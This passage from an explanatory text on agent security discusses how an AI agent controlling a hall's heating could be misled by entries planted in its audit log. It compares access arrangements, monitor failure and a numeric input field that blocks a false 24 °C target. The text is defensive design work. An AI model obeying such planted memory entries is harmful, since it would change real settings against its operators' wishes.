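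### A log that the controller cannot read

Memory poisoning works only if a stored entry can influence a later command. If the hall's agent cannot read its audit log, a planted entry there cannot directly change the heating. Read-only access is not enough, because it stops the agent from changing the log but still lets planted entries influence its commands.

| Arrangement | How a planted entry could affect a command | What the hall gives up |
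|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and reads its own notes | Directly, at the next retrieval | Nothing |
| Operators write notes, and the agent reads them | Through an operator's mistake or a stolen login | The agent's own lessons from past runs |
| The agent cannot read the log, but a model-based monitor can | Through a wrong verdict from the monitor | The agent's access to old entries |
| Only people and simple checking programs read the log | Through a person's decision or a forged event | The agent's access to old entries, and quick searches by a model |

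The separation between the log and the agent has to cover the surrounding software too. If a program copies log entries into the agent's context after a restart, or saves an auditor's summary among the agent's notes, the log's contents can reach the agent again. An auditor who uses a language model to search the log can also get misleading results, but a person can check them before anyone changes a rule.

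The agent's loss depends on how much it would have learned from the log. The greenhouse controller would lose its record of the past runs that steadied it, but the agents that reproduced research papers gained nothing from a saved copy of their complete history.

The managers can still return selected information to the agent in a form that makes manipulation difficult. For example, they could enter the evening target in a field that accepts only numbers from 16 to 22. The agent would get the setting it needs, and the field would reject both the false 24 °C and any text justifying it.
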